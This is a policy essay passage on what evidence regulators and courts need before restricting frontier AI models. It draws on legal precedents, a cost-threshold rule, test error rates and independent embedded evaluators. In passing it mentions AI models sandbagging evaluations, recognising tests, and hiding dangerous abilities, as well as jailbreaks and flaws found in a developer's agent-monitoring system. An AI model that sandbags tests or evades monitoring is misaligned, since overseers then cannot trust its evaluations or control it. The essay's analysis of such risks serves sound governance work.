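Four years later, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a rule on benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, based largely on evidence from workers exposed to far more than 10. OSHA presumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. It did not try to show that exposure at 10 parts per million was dangerous.

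Four justices held that OSHA had to find that workers faced a significant risk, and that a change in practices could reduce it, before setting a limit, because a "safe" workplace need not be "risk-free". OSHA could not instead make companies prove that a safe level existed. A fifth justice, William Rehnquist, also voted against the rule, but because he thought Congress had given OSHA too little guidance on how safe workplaces had to be.

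Justice John Paul Stevens gave two examples to show what "significant" might mean. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance that a drink of chlorinated water will cause a fatal cancer is plainly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing petrol vapour will be fatal. He left it to the agency to draw the line somewhere between these odds, which differ by a factor of a million. Only two other justices joined this part of his opinion. Both figures describe the risk to one exposed person, so a regulator could not simply apply them to the chance that an AI model helps to cause an epidemic.

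OSHA's argument closely resembles the argument for making AI developers prove that their models are safe. The justices rejected it because Congress had not given the agency that power, but Congress could grant such a power for AI. Congress already requires drug companies to show that new medicines are safe and effective, and the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would put a similar burden on AI developers. The Benzene case is therefore an obstacle mainly for an agency that tries to impose such a rule under a vaguer statute.

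Stevens also wrote that OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability, and that it could risk "error on the side of overprotection" where reputable scientists supported its cautious assumptions. If it set a limit of 5 parts per million, it could still require monitoring and medical tests below that level to check whether the limit was right. This resembles the case for rules that gather evidence, but here the monitoring would accompany a restriction rather than precede it.

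In 1987 OSHA issued the limit of 1 part per million again, this time with estimates of the deaths it would prevent. The same rule was lawful once the agency had made those estimates, but workers had waited nine years since the first attempt.

### Deference to scientists, reasons for everyone

Judges rarely understand the science as well as an agency's staff do, so they usually defer to the agency on technical questions. The leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed power plants, it assumed that waste in permanent storage would release nothing harmful into the environment, although nobody had yet built a permanent storage site. The justices upheld the assumption 8–0, reasoning that courts should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the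 frontiers of science". The commission had also discussed the uncertainty openly and offset the optimistic assumption with pessimistic ones elsewhere in its estimates.

Supporters of regulation often like this principle, but in *Baltimore Gas* it protected a decision that made licensing easier. An AI agency that looked at a score of 56% and decided to do nothing could rely on the same principle.

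Less than three weeks later, the same court limited that deference in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. The government had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. In 1981, under a new president, the highway safety agency cancelled the requirement. It reasoned that manufacturers were choosing belts that passengers could detach, so the safety benefits had become uncertain. The justices unanimously found the decision arbitrary because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. Five of them added that it had dismissed the belts too quickly. They explained that an agency may act under uncertainty, but it must discuss the evidence it has and connect that evidence to its choice, rather than just recite the words "substantial uncertainty".

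*State Farm* applies whether an agency imposes a restriction or lifts one. Under this ruling, doubt about tests is not enough to justify either decision, though both sides of the AI dispute tend to treat it as a complete argument.

### Who decides what the law means

Until 2024, judges also accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They still defer to agencies on facts and policy, and Congress can leave a choice to an agency, for instance by telling it to do what is "appropriate".

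Suppose a law lets an official block models that pose an "unacceptable risk". A judge would decide whether that phrase can cover a risk nobody has measured. The official would decide whether a particular model poses such a risk, and the judge would give that decision some deference. *Ethyl* probably survives this change, because the D.C. Circuit gave the EPA's reading of "will endanger" great deference but also concluded that it was the correct one.

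An agency would need a suitable statute before its evidence mattered in court. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* predicts that courts would quickly stop a mandatory licensing scheme that lacked a plausible basis in law. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect Congress would have to pass a new law, because the Supreme Court wants clear authorisation for agency decisions of great economic and political importance. They favour licensing, but worry that agency procedure may be too slow for AI.

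Regulating openly published models also raises free speech questions. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, though they acknowledge that the law is unsettled. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) sees only a narrow path for federal rules on these models. Open models may therefore be the hardest to regulate lawfully, even though mistakes with them are the hardest to reverse.

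### Europe's bar on hypothetical risk

The EU's treaties name the precautionary principle as a basis of environmental policy, and its courts have extended it to public health. Under the European Commission's February 2000 communication on the principle, regulators may act on inconclusive evidence, but only after a scientific assessment has given them reasonable grounds for concern. Their measures should be proportionate, consistent with the treatment of similar products, and based on the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. Regulators should revise a measure as knowledge improves, and may assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

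European law already required companies to show that medicines and pesticides were safe before selling them. For products without such a requirement, the Commission would let regulators put the burden of proof on the producer in particular cases, but not as a general rule.

*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) tested these ideas in a dispute over virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria in people, making related human medicines useless. The EU's scientific committee had advised that the practice posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned it. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, withdrew the drug's authorisation anyway, and Pfizer, the only producer, sued.

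The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It held that regulators cannot act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning conjecture that no science supports, and cannot demand zero risk. But they need not wait for conclusive proof if the available data adequately support their concern. They may also reject their scientific advisers' conclusion if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality. The Council had relied partly on a study of resistance passing between bacteria in live rats. The Commission also had to re-examine the ban by a set date in the light of new research.

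In *Gowan* (2010), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld limits on the fungicide fenarimol while scientists were still developing agreed methods of testing for its suspected harm. The EU had approved fenarimol for only 18 months and only on certain crops because it might disrupt hormones. The court required regulators to assess the risk using the most reliable and recent science. If the results were inconclusive but real harm to health was likely if the risk materialised, regulators could restrict the product, provided they did not discriminate between companies.

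Zoe Lofgren's complaint that AI evaluations were "significantly underdeveloped" would therefore not be enough to overturn a European restriction. But a European regulator would need more than the lack of a safety guarantee to justify a restriction. The reported American demand in June 2026 that Anthropic guarantee Fable 5 against every jailbreak looks like the zero-risk standard that the *Pfizer* judges ruled out.

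The duty to review a precautionary measure depends more on new knowledge than on a fixed date. The Commission said in 2000 that such a measure may stay in place while the science is incomplete and the risk is too high for society to accept. In AI, new evidence can arrive within months, so a regulator who left an order unreviewed for two years would have trouble defending it.

### An invented order and two records

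Suppose Congress lets an agency restrict any model that poses "a significant risk" of helping people cause mass casualties. The agency orders the developer of the model that scored 56% to withhold it until it has stronger safeguards. The developer sues, arguing that the questions had leaked, that a written quiz is not laboratory work, and that models already on sale are just as capable.

American judges would normally consider only the record, meaning the evidence and reasons the agency had when it acted. Here are two invented records for the same order:

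| Issue | Thin record | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Nobody has shown that the model is safe | The model would significantly help people with basic training make a named type of pathogen |
| Score | 56% in a single test | 56%, then 61% and 64%, with ten times more computing power each time |
| Leaked questions | No check | 54% on 100 new, unpublished questions |
| Link to real harm | None given | A small trial in which biologists wrote better plans with the model, and a statement of the trial's limits |
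| Models already on sale | Not mentioned | The best of them scores 38% under the same conditions |
| Milder measures | Not considered | The agency explains why monitoring alone would come too late |
| Length | Until the developer proves safety | Six months, renewable only on fresh evidence |

The thin record would probably fail in court. The agency repeats OSHA's mistake of making the company prove safety, and it doesn't address milder measures or rival models, the kind of omission that led the court to reject the seat-belt decision. In Europe, the developer could argue that the risk is purely hypothetical.

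A judge might be especially impatient with an agency that had not addressed the leaked questions. OSHA had also banned skin contact with liquid benzene, although studies disagreed about whether skin absorbs it. A lower court held that OSHA had to test this before imposing the ban, because a simple test could settle the matter. The U.S. Supreme Court thought this might be right but did not decide the point. Writing 100 new questions is much easier than running a laboratory trial, so an agency that had not written them would look careless.

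A court would probably accept the full record, though the lawyer could challenge every part of it. The score on the new questions has a margin of error of about ten points, and the trial was small. But the judges in *Ethyl* let the EPA draw a conclusion from many studies that were each inconclusive. The agency has also answered each of the developer's objections, which matters more to a court than whether every answer is convincing.

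The result could reverse if the best model on sale scored 57%. Withholding this one would then hardly reduce the danger, and the agency would struggle to show that its order lessened a significant risk. It would need another reason for the order, such as evidence that the model on sale had much stronger safeguards.

A court may uphold an order that is unwise. An agency with the full record could also have decided that 64% on a quiz and one small trial did not justify a restriction, and a court would probably uphold that decision too if the agency explained it equally well. Judges can make a regulator use the evidence honestly, but they mostly leave it to the regulator and the legislature to decide whether to risk restricting too much or too little.

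Courts may also rule too late. The EPA's lead rule spent more than two years in the courts, by which time an AI model would be obsolete. The early ruling on whether to suspend an order during the lawsuit could therefore matter more than the final judgment. In 1977 a court blocked OSHA's emergency limit on benzene two days before it was due to take effect, and the agency abandoned it.

### When the government invokes national security

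The order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 had a similarly thin record, at least in public. A court applying *State Farm* would probably have struck it down. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export-control law, which removes most of the ordinary checks.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without publishing a proposal or inviting comments. The company also can't bring the usual lawsuit, because *Administrative procedure*, a section of the U.S. Code, exempts export-control decisions, with two exceptions, from the general law on how agencies make rules and how courts review them. Courts use that general law to strike down "arbitrary" decisions, as in the seat-belt case. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the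 official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order had not gone through a review by other agencies and did not need one.

Lawyers found several grounds on which a company can still argue that the government exceeded its legal powers. Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but restricted access for every foreign national. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user receives answers but never sees the weights or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions from 2009 to 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not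 cover it.

The government could defend the restriction. Rozenshtein considers its legal basis plausible, because export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might include instructions for a cyberattack. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not identify any dangerous answers. It adds that the government will probably also argue that foreign companies could use the answers to train copies of the model. Mayer Brown calls the worldwide restriction unprecedented but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

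Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5, asked a court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Almost all of the dispute was about the meaning of "export", so a judge could have ruled for either side without deciding whether Amazon's jailbreak was dangerous. The government lifted the controls a week after the request, which made the case much less urgent.

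Such challenges are also hard to win. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared claiming, outside the ordinary review process, that an agency had exceeded its powers to a "Hail Mary pass", a long throw in American football that rarely succeeds. *Loper Bright* may help challengers less than it seems to, because the Court based it on the review law from which export controls are exempt.

Courts can limit what the government does even when it cites national security. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled that a Chinese-owned company, which the president had ordered to sell wind farms near a navy site, had a constitutional right to see and respond to the unclassified evidence. That right protected property the company already owned, and a court might not treat permission to serve foreign customers the same way. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the Defense Department from treating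 Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, as LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* recounts. Anthropic was still fighting that designation in June.

This difference in review encourages officials to avoid scrutiny, especially when their evidence is weak. An agency acting under a testing law would have to defend its reading of a doubtful score, while the Commerce Department can restrict the same model by private letter and explain very little. Congress could remove that incentive by requiring written reasons and ordinary review whenever the government restricts a model because of what it can do. Judges could read classified test results in private, as they already do in other national-security cases.

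## An evidence standard that regulators could defend

A regulator with a doubtful test result could mistakenly restrict a harmless model or let a dangerous one onto the market. No test can settle which mistake is worse, because that is partly a question of values. The health-security official and the rival developer's lawyer could agree on the exact probability that the model scoring 56% is dangerous and still disagree about restricting it, because the official is thinking of the people an attack would kill and the lawyer is thinking of the research and business a restriction would stop. But a regulator can say openly how it weighs the two mistakes, so that others can challenge that weighting.

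### When a restriction is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *L* the loss if a dangerous model goes on sale unrestricted, *C* the cost of restricting the model, and *e* the share of the loss that the restriction would avert. Without a restriction, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, it is *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*, because society pays for the restriction and still suffers whatever harm it fails to prevent. Restricting the model is therefore the better choice when

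*p* > *C*/(*eL*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a dangerous model would cause $20 billion of harm and that a restriction would avert half of it. A short hold costing $200 million is then justified if the probability of danger is above 2% ($200 million divided by $10 billion), while a long ban costing $1 billion is justified only if the probability is above 10%.

Engineers use a similar rule. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) sets the threshold for approval at the cost of a wrong rejection divided by the combined cost of a wrong rejection and a wrong acceptance. Applied to AI models, this rule would count the cost of restriction only when the model turns out to be harmless, which would lower the two thresholds slightly, to about 1.96% and 9.1%.

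Much of the disagreement between the official and the lawyer could be about *L*. If the official expects a loss of $200 billion, the ban is justified at any probability above 1%. If the lawyer expects a loss of $2 billion, even the short hold is justified only above 20%.

The value of *e* can matter just as much. If equally capable models are already on sale, withholding one more might avert only 1% of the loss. The threshold for the short hold would then be 100%, so the hold would never be worthwhile. The public case for the Fable 5 order was weakest on this point because weaker models could do what Amazon had demonstrated.

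### What a test result changes

Suppose that 5% of models like this one are dangerous, so that out of 1,000 such models, 50 are dangerous and 950 are harmless. Even before anyone runs a test, that risk is enough to justify the hold, but not the ban. The table shows what the regulator should conclude from tests of different quality.

| Test | Result | Dangerous models with this result | Harmless models with this result | Probability of danger | Justified action |
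|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of dangerous models, wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones | Pass | 5 | 855 | 0.6% | Neither |
| Catches 50%, wrongly flags 10% | Pass | 25 | 855 | 2.8% | Hold |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% | Fail | 45 | 95 | 32% | Ban |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 50% | Fail | 45 | 475 | 8.7% | Hold |

Doubt about how many dangerous models the test catches reverses the decision on the hold, while doubt about false alarms reverses the decision on the ban.

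Advocates of precaution usually stress the elicitation gap and sandbagging, which make a test catch fewer dangerous models. These problems make a pass less reassuring but have much less effect on what a fail means. Even if the test caught only half of dangerous models, a model that failed would have a 21% chance of being dangerous, enough for the ban. Opponents of test-based rules stress contamination and weak construct validity, which can produce false alarms. A fail is then weaker evidence of danger, but the meaning of a pass hardly changes. If the test wrongly flagged half of harmless models, a model that passed would still have only a 1% chance of being dangerous.

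The regulator does not need exact error rates. In this example, passing the test is enough for a model to avoid the hold if the test catches more than about 65% of dangerous models, and failing is enough to justify the ban if the test wrongly flags fewer than about 43% of harmless ones. The two sides can therefore argue about whether each rate is above or below its threshold, which is easier than measuring the rates exactly.

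Testers could estimate the catch rate by planting models that hide a dangerous ability, as the UK's AI Security Institute did in its auditing contest. But planted models may be easier or harder to catch than real ones. A test may also have different catch rates for different levels of danger. For example, it might catch most models that could help a student but miss most of those that could help a specialist. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) defines a test's sensitivity separately for each level, partly because evaluators expect to test for severe abilities differently.

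### What the rule leaves out

The result depends on the starting probability, which nobody knows. If 20% of models like this one were dangerous, a model that passed the better test would still have a 2.7% chance of being dangerous, and the hold would be justified. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations because nobody has a sound basis for the numbers. Their objection is decisive against a regulator who presents 5% as a measurement, but weaker against one who uses the formula to find out which disagreements would change the decision.

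The rule also breaks down when the possible loss is enormous. If *L* is $20 trillion, the threshold for the ban falls to 0.01%. A pass on the better test leaves a probability almost 60 times as high, and no realistic test could clear any model. Someone who puts no limit on the loss from human extinction would have to accept any restriction, at any cost, for any probability above zero, however good the tests became. The cost of restricting a model could also be huge, if the model would have helped to cure a common disease. A regulator who caps one of these sums but not the other has largely decided whether to restrict the model before seeing any test results.

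Finally, the rule adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. The developer and its customers would bear most of the losses from a hold, while the victims of an attack might never have used the model.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes how engineers have handled part of this problem. They distinguish individual risk, the chance that a particular person will die in a given year, from societal risk, which concerns single events that kill many people. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people.

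A limit on individual risk alone would be too weak for AI. Suppose a model created a 1% chance each year of an attack that killed a million Americans. The expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year. In a population of about 340 million, that is one death per 34,000 people, well within Starr's limit. Anyone who would want the government to prevent such an attack needs a separate limit on large disasters.

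### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Starr thought technologists in a democracy should measure risks and let elected governments decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over both jobs. Their paper is mainly about military AI, where they fear talk of an arms race with China is lowering standards that took decades to establish.

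Their division of labour fits the decision rule. A legislature could decide what counts as a catastrophe and how much it would pay to reduce the chance of one. Evaluators would then estimate the probability of danger. The state laws in force or soon to take effect leave both jobs largely to the developer.

Khlaaf and Myers West also dismiss existential risks from AI as speculative. But a legislature that had heard the evidence might take those risks seriously, and by their own argument the decision would belong to the legislature. Elected officials would also need help estimating what a hold would cost developers. Developers know that cost best, but they have a reason to exaggerate it. Tran and colleagues note that regulators give particular weight to data and research in public comments, so a regulator should ask somebody without a stake to check the developer's estimate.

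### Stating the claim before the test

Suppose a test catches a dangerous model 90% of the time. A developer that runs ten versions of the test on a dangerous model has a 65% chance of being able to report a pass (1 − 0.9¹⁰, if the versions err independently). Likewise, if each version wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, an official who runs ten has a 65% chance of finding a reason to restrict a harmless one. Both should therefore have to say beforehand which claim they are testing, how they will test it, and what result would count against it.

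Several organisations already favour testing specific claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. OpenAI thinks the most useful reports specify which claim the test was designed to examine. *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, points out that testing a claim is suited to a yes-or-no finding, and that consumer protection law often already provides remedies for false claims.

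A developer that chooses its own claims can choose easy ones. "The model cannot make a pathogen unaided" is much easier to defend than "the model gives a trained biologist no significant help". NTIA describes evaluations based on criteria that the developer did not set. A regulator could write the claims for a few severe dangers and let developers add others.

Fixed pass marks can also be gamed. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator who sees only what an AI service produces. It proves that such a regulator can keep out every company that breaks the rules, without driving away any that follow them, if and only if the patterns of results that break the rules form a "credal set", a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convexity here means that a random mixture of services that fail must also fail.

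A list of separate pass marks often violates that condition. Suppose a law requires a service to refuse at least 60% of harmful requests about biology and 60% of those about hacking. A company has one model that refuses 90% of the biology requests and 40% of the hacking requests, and another with those figures reversed. Each model fails on its own. But if the company sends each request to one of the two at random, its service refuses 65% of both kinds and passes. An attacker could then repeat a refused request until it reached the model that is weaker on that subject.

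Singh and colleagues simulated the same trick with a regulator that forbade three patterns of results. A company that mixed all three patterns got a licence from a regulator that checked for each one separately, but not from one that checked for every mixture. However, banning all the mixtures can also exclude some companies that follow the rules. The regulator could instead set a single threshold for a weighted average of the results, or get enough access to test each model individually.

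Singh and colleagues also work out how strict a test has to be to deter cheating. In their model, the company has the burden of proof, because the test's starting assumption is that the company breaks the rules. Suppose that applying for a licence costs $10 million and a licence is worth $1 billion. Cheating is unprofitable only if the test passes no more than 1% of rule-breakers, because a 1% chance of $1 billion is worth $10 million. A test that missed half of dangerous models would be far too lenient to deter cheating.

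The model assumes that each company knows whether it complies. But a developer may not know that its AI model is dangerous, and a fee cannot deter an honest mistake. The result is therefore more useful against deliberate cheating, such as designing an AI model to sandbag evaluations, than against ignorance.

### Showing how hard the testers tried

Scores can be hard to compare even when they come from the same company. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, reports that Anthropic switched between averaging five and ten trials for its models' GPQA scores. On a mathematics competition, OpenAI used the most common of 64 answers to score o1, but the most common of eight to score o3. By GPT-5, it seemed to have dropped this method and added tools. OpenAI warned readers not to compare scores with and without tools, but it did not give the number of trials for many of its results.

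Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM, a reporting framework, to examine which parts of their chemical and biological testing methods developers described or omitted in three of the most detailed model reports from spring 2025. A regulator could make such a framework compulsory and refuse to count a passing result if the report omitted the computing budget, tools or number of attempts.

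Publishing some details of an evaluation would help an attacker or spoil the test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators publish their uncertainty and possible sources of error but withhold details that could enable misuse. The regulator should still see those details in confidence, because otherwise a developer would have an easy excuse for hiding a weak method.

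A more serious objection is that developers can easily fake effort. A developer could use five million tokens per question with a poor scaffold and report the high total. A regulator should therefore ask how the score changed as effort rose, and whether the same methods had revealed abilities in models known to have hidden ones.

### Testing by independent evaluators

A second test is most useful if it has different weaknesses from the first. If two tests each catch half of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent, a model that passes both has a 1.6% chance of being dangerous, which is below the 2% threshold for the hold. If both tests miss the same models, perhaps because those models recognise both as tests, the probability stays at about 3%. Acting on an alarm from either test would also increase the share of harmless models flagged from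 10% to up to 19%.

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) warn in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that several measurements may agree only because they share a bias. A second evaluator should therefore write new questions and use different methods rather than only rerun the developer's test.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that a leading AI conference should require safety claims to be reproducible. But outsiders cannot repeat a test on a model they cannot access, and much of the evidence about AI agents is in companies' own systems.

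Embedded evaluators would have that access, usually while working in the developer's offices. Governments already inspect nuclear plants, banks and meat producers on site. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first AI pilot, which took place in March 2026. In it, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

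Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators start with how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and how well its models are aligned. They want the work to be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information but not unwelcome findings, and the evaluators would say whether any redaction affected their conclusions.

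In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Daniel Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree about how far governments should restrict AI. The letter asks companies to:

- choose evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern, and that have no other significant business with them
- never make payment depend on the findings
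- use several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements
- limit redactions in time and to stated interests such as security and privacy
- give evaluators the access of senior staff who do similar work, and protect them from retaliation

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market rate. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome and takes staff who have a financial interest off the evaluation. These rules deal with the most obvious conflicts, but an evaluator whose fee is fixed in advance may still want the company to hire it again. In its letter, the Forum asks for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. A levy on all large developers, with a public body choosing who tests whom, would provide it.

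Companies have so far offered less than the letter asks for. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one agreement, under which six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months with "scoped rules of access". Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to judge how far to trust a report that finds no problems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

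Brookings' warning that access is not evidence would apply even if companies gave evaluators everything they wanted. Apollo worries that findings may "carry little weight in actual decisions". Charnock and colleagues propose making a senior employee accountable for the company's response and sending serious concerns to the board. They would involve the government later, as the practice matures and if other measures have failed. It would be wiser to send serious findings to the regulator from the start, because the board may have the same commercial reasons as the managers to ignore them.

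Evaluators who spend months among a company's staff may come to share its assumptions. Using several organisations and rotating people would help. Even excellent evaluators could not certify that a model is safe. The AI Security Institute judged the science too new for outside tests to give confident assurance of that. Evaluators can supply evidence, but someone else still has to weigh the two mistakes.

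### What to do when the evidence is inconclusive

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose requiring developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, for instance that the testers have considered all the main threats and drawn out the model's full abilities, and that the proxy tasks are valid. Development would halt if the tests showed unacceptable danger or if the developer could not justify the assumptions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that regulators might eventually have to approve training runs in advance, and that a run should go ahead only if they can be assured that its risks are low enough.

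Making developers write down their assumptions is a good idea whatever the default, because critics can then see which ones to examine. But Barnett and Thiergart themselves think many of the assumptions cannot be well justified at present. Their default would therefore halt much of today's leading AI development, as would any law that demanded proof of safety.

Mukundan and colleagues offer a milder approach, though they are writing about AI systems that judge people, such as job applicants, not dangerous models. They want an institution to prepare a "validity case", which states the claim it relies on, the evidence for it and the limits of its use. If the evidence falls short, the institution might have to narrow the use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider past decisions. Where the evidence supports only a range of values, they ask whether the proposed action would be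 justified throughout that range.

A regulator could use the same principle. Suppose a model has passed its test, but nobody knows whether the test catches 90% of dangerous models or only half. The probability of danger is then somewhere between 0.6% and 2.8%. The hold is justified at the top of this range but not at the bottom. Safeguards that cost $50 million and prevented half the loss would be justified at any probability above 0.5%, which includes the whole range. By default, the regulator would therefore require the safeguards and allow the release.

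This default works badly for openly published models, since users can remove the safeguards and *e* may be close to zero. The regulator would have to choose between delaying publication and allowing it. A legislature could reasonably favour delay when the suspected danger is a biological weapon, though delay would hinder open research.

Any default rule for unclear evidence gives the side it favours a reason to keep the evidence unclear. If doubt allows a model's release, the developer gains from vague tests, and if doubt blocks release, an official who wants that outcome gains from ignoring new evidence. Regulators can counter this by counting each doubt against whoever could most easily have settled it. A developer can easily run its model for longer, so doubt about whether testing drew out the model's full abilities should usually count against the developer. A government testing centre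 can easily write 100 unpublished questions, so doubt about whether test questions leaked should count against a government that has not written any.

### Expiry dates, reasons and appeals

Both clearances and restrictions should expire, because at the pace METR measured in 2026, even a six-month-old result may be out of date. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that the law should require continuing evaluation instead of occasional assessments. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* also recommends testing throughout a system's life, along with qualified examiners and a balance between standard tests and tests adapted to local languages and uses. The roadmap sets no threshold for how good the evidence must be.

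An expiry date protects a developer only if renewal is difficult. Five short holds at $200 million each would cost as much as the long ban, but if the regulator considered each hold alone, each would need to meet only the 2% threshold. Each renewal should therefore require new evidence, and the regulator should count the total cost of all the holds. An expiry date also has no effect on openly published models once people have downloaded them, so a regulator should require stronger evidence before clearing their release.

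Written reasons would make it much harder to hide a value judgement behind a test score. Courts already expect agencies to connect their evidence to their decisions. A regulator could go further and publish its range for each term in the rule, along with the finding that would change its decision. In the invented example, it could say it would lift the hold if the developer showed that the test caught more than 65% of dangerous models. In June 2026, Anthropic had no such statement to work from.

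An official who gives no probability still has to guess at one. Critics could object that publishing the number makes the guess look scientific, which is a good reason to publish ranges and admit which figures are guesses. A slow appeal would be worthless to the developer, but automatically pausing the order during an appeal could let a dangerous model out. The regulator could make an urgent order take effect at once, publish its reasons within a few days, and send the dispute to an independent panel with access to any secret evidence. The order would lapse if the panel had not ruled by a fixed date.

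### Matching the evidence to the action

A regulator should need stronger evidence for a harsher action, but can act on weaker evidence when the possible harm is severe and hard to reverse. Mukundan and colleagues likewise want assessors to consider whether anyone could detect an error and undo its consequences. They also warn against averaging everything into one risk score, because strong evidence on one point could hide a serious weakness on another.

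A standard that depends on severity is easy to abuse, because an official can claim that almost any model might help cause a pandemic. The regulator should therefore have to describe a plausible route from the model's abilities to the harm, and explain why other safeguards along that route would not be enough. The standard should also consider how reversible a mistake would be, whether the mistake is holding back a safe model or releasing a dangerous one. A large company can recover from a hold of a few weeks, but a start-up may not survive a hold of a year.

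Under the standard in the table below, the developer of the model that scored 56% would have to disclose its results and testing conditions and accept an audit. The developer would also have to add safeguards, because a modest safety margin raises the score above 60%. Regulators could impose a hold only if tests on unpublished questions confirmed the result and evidence showed that the model added to the danger from models already on sale. A single quiz score could not justify a ban. The thresholds come from the invented example, and a legislature that weighed the two mistakes differently would choose others.

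| Action | Evidence needed | Threshold in the example | When the action ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The model belongs to a class that could plausibly cause severe harm | None, since the aim is to gather evidence | When the class no longer raises concern |
| Audit | The same as for disclosure; a closer inspection needs signs of missing or misleading information | None, since the aim is to check evidence | After each audit, with a new one on a fixed schedule |
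| Safeguards | A plausible route to severe harm, and a score that could reach the danger level once the regulator adds a safety margin | 0.5% | When harder testing brings the probability below the threshold |
| Temporary hold | Confirmation on unpublished material, evidence of added danger, and a reason why the delay would help | 2% | On a fixed date, unless new evidence justifies renewal |
| Ban | Agreement between independent evaluators using different methods, evidence linking the scores to real harm, and reasons why milder measures would fail | 10% | At a scheduled review, unless the regulator can justify the ban again |
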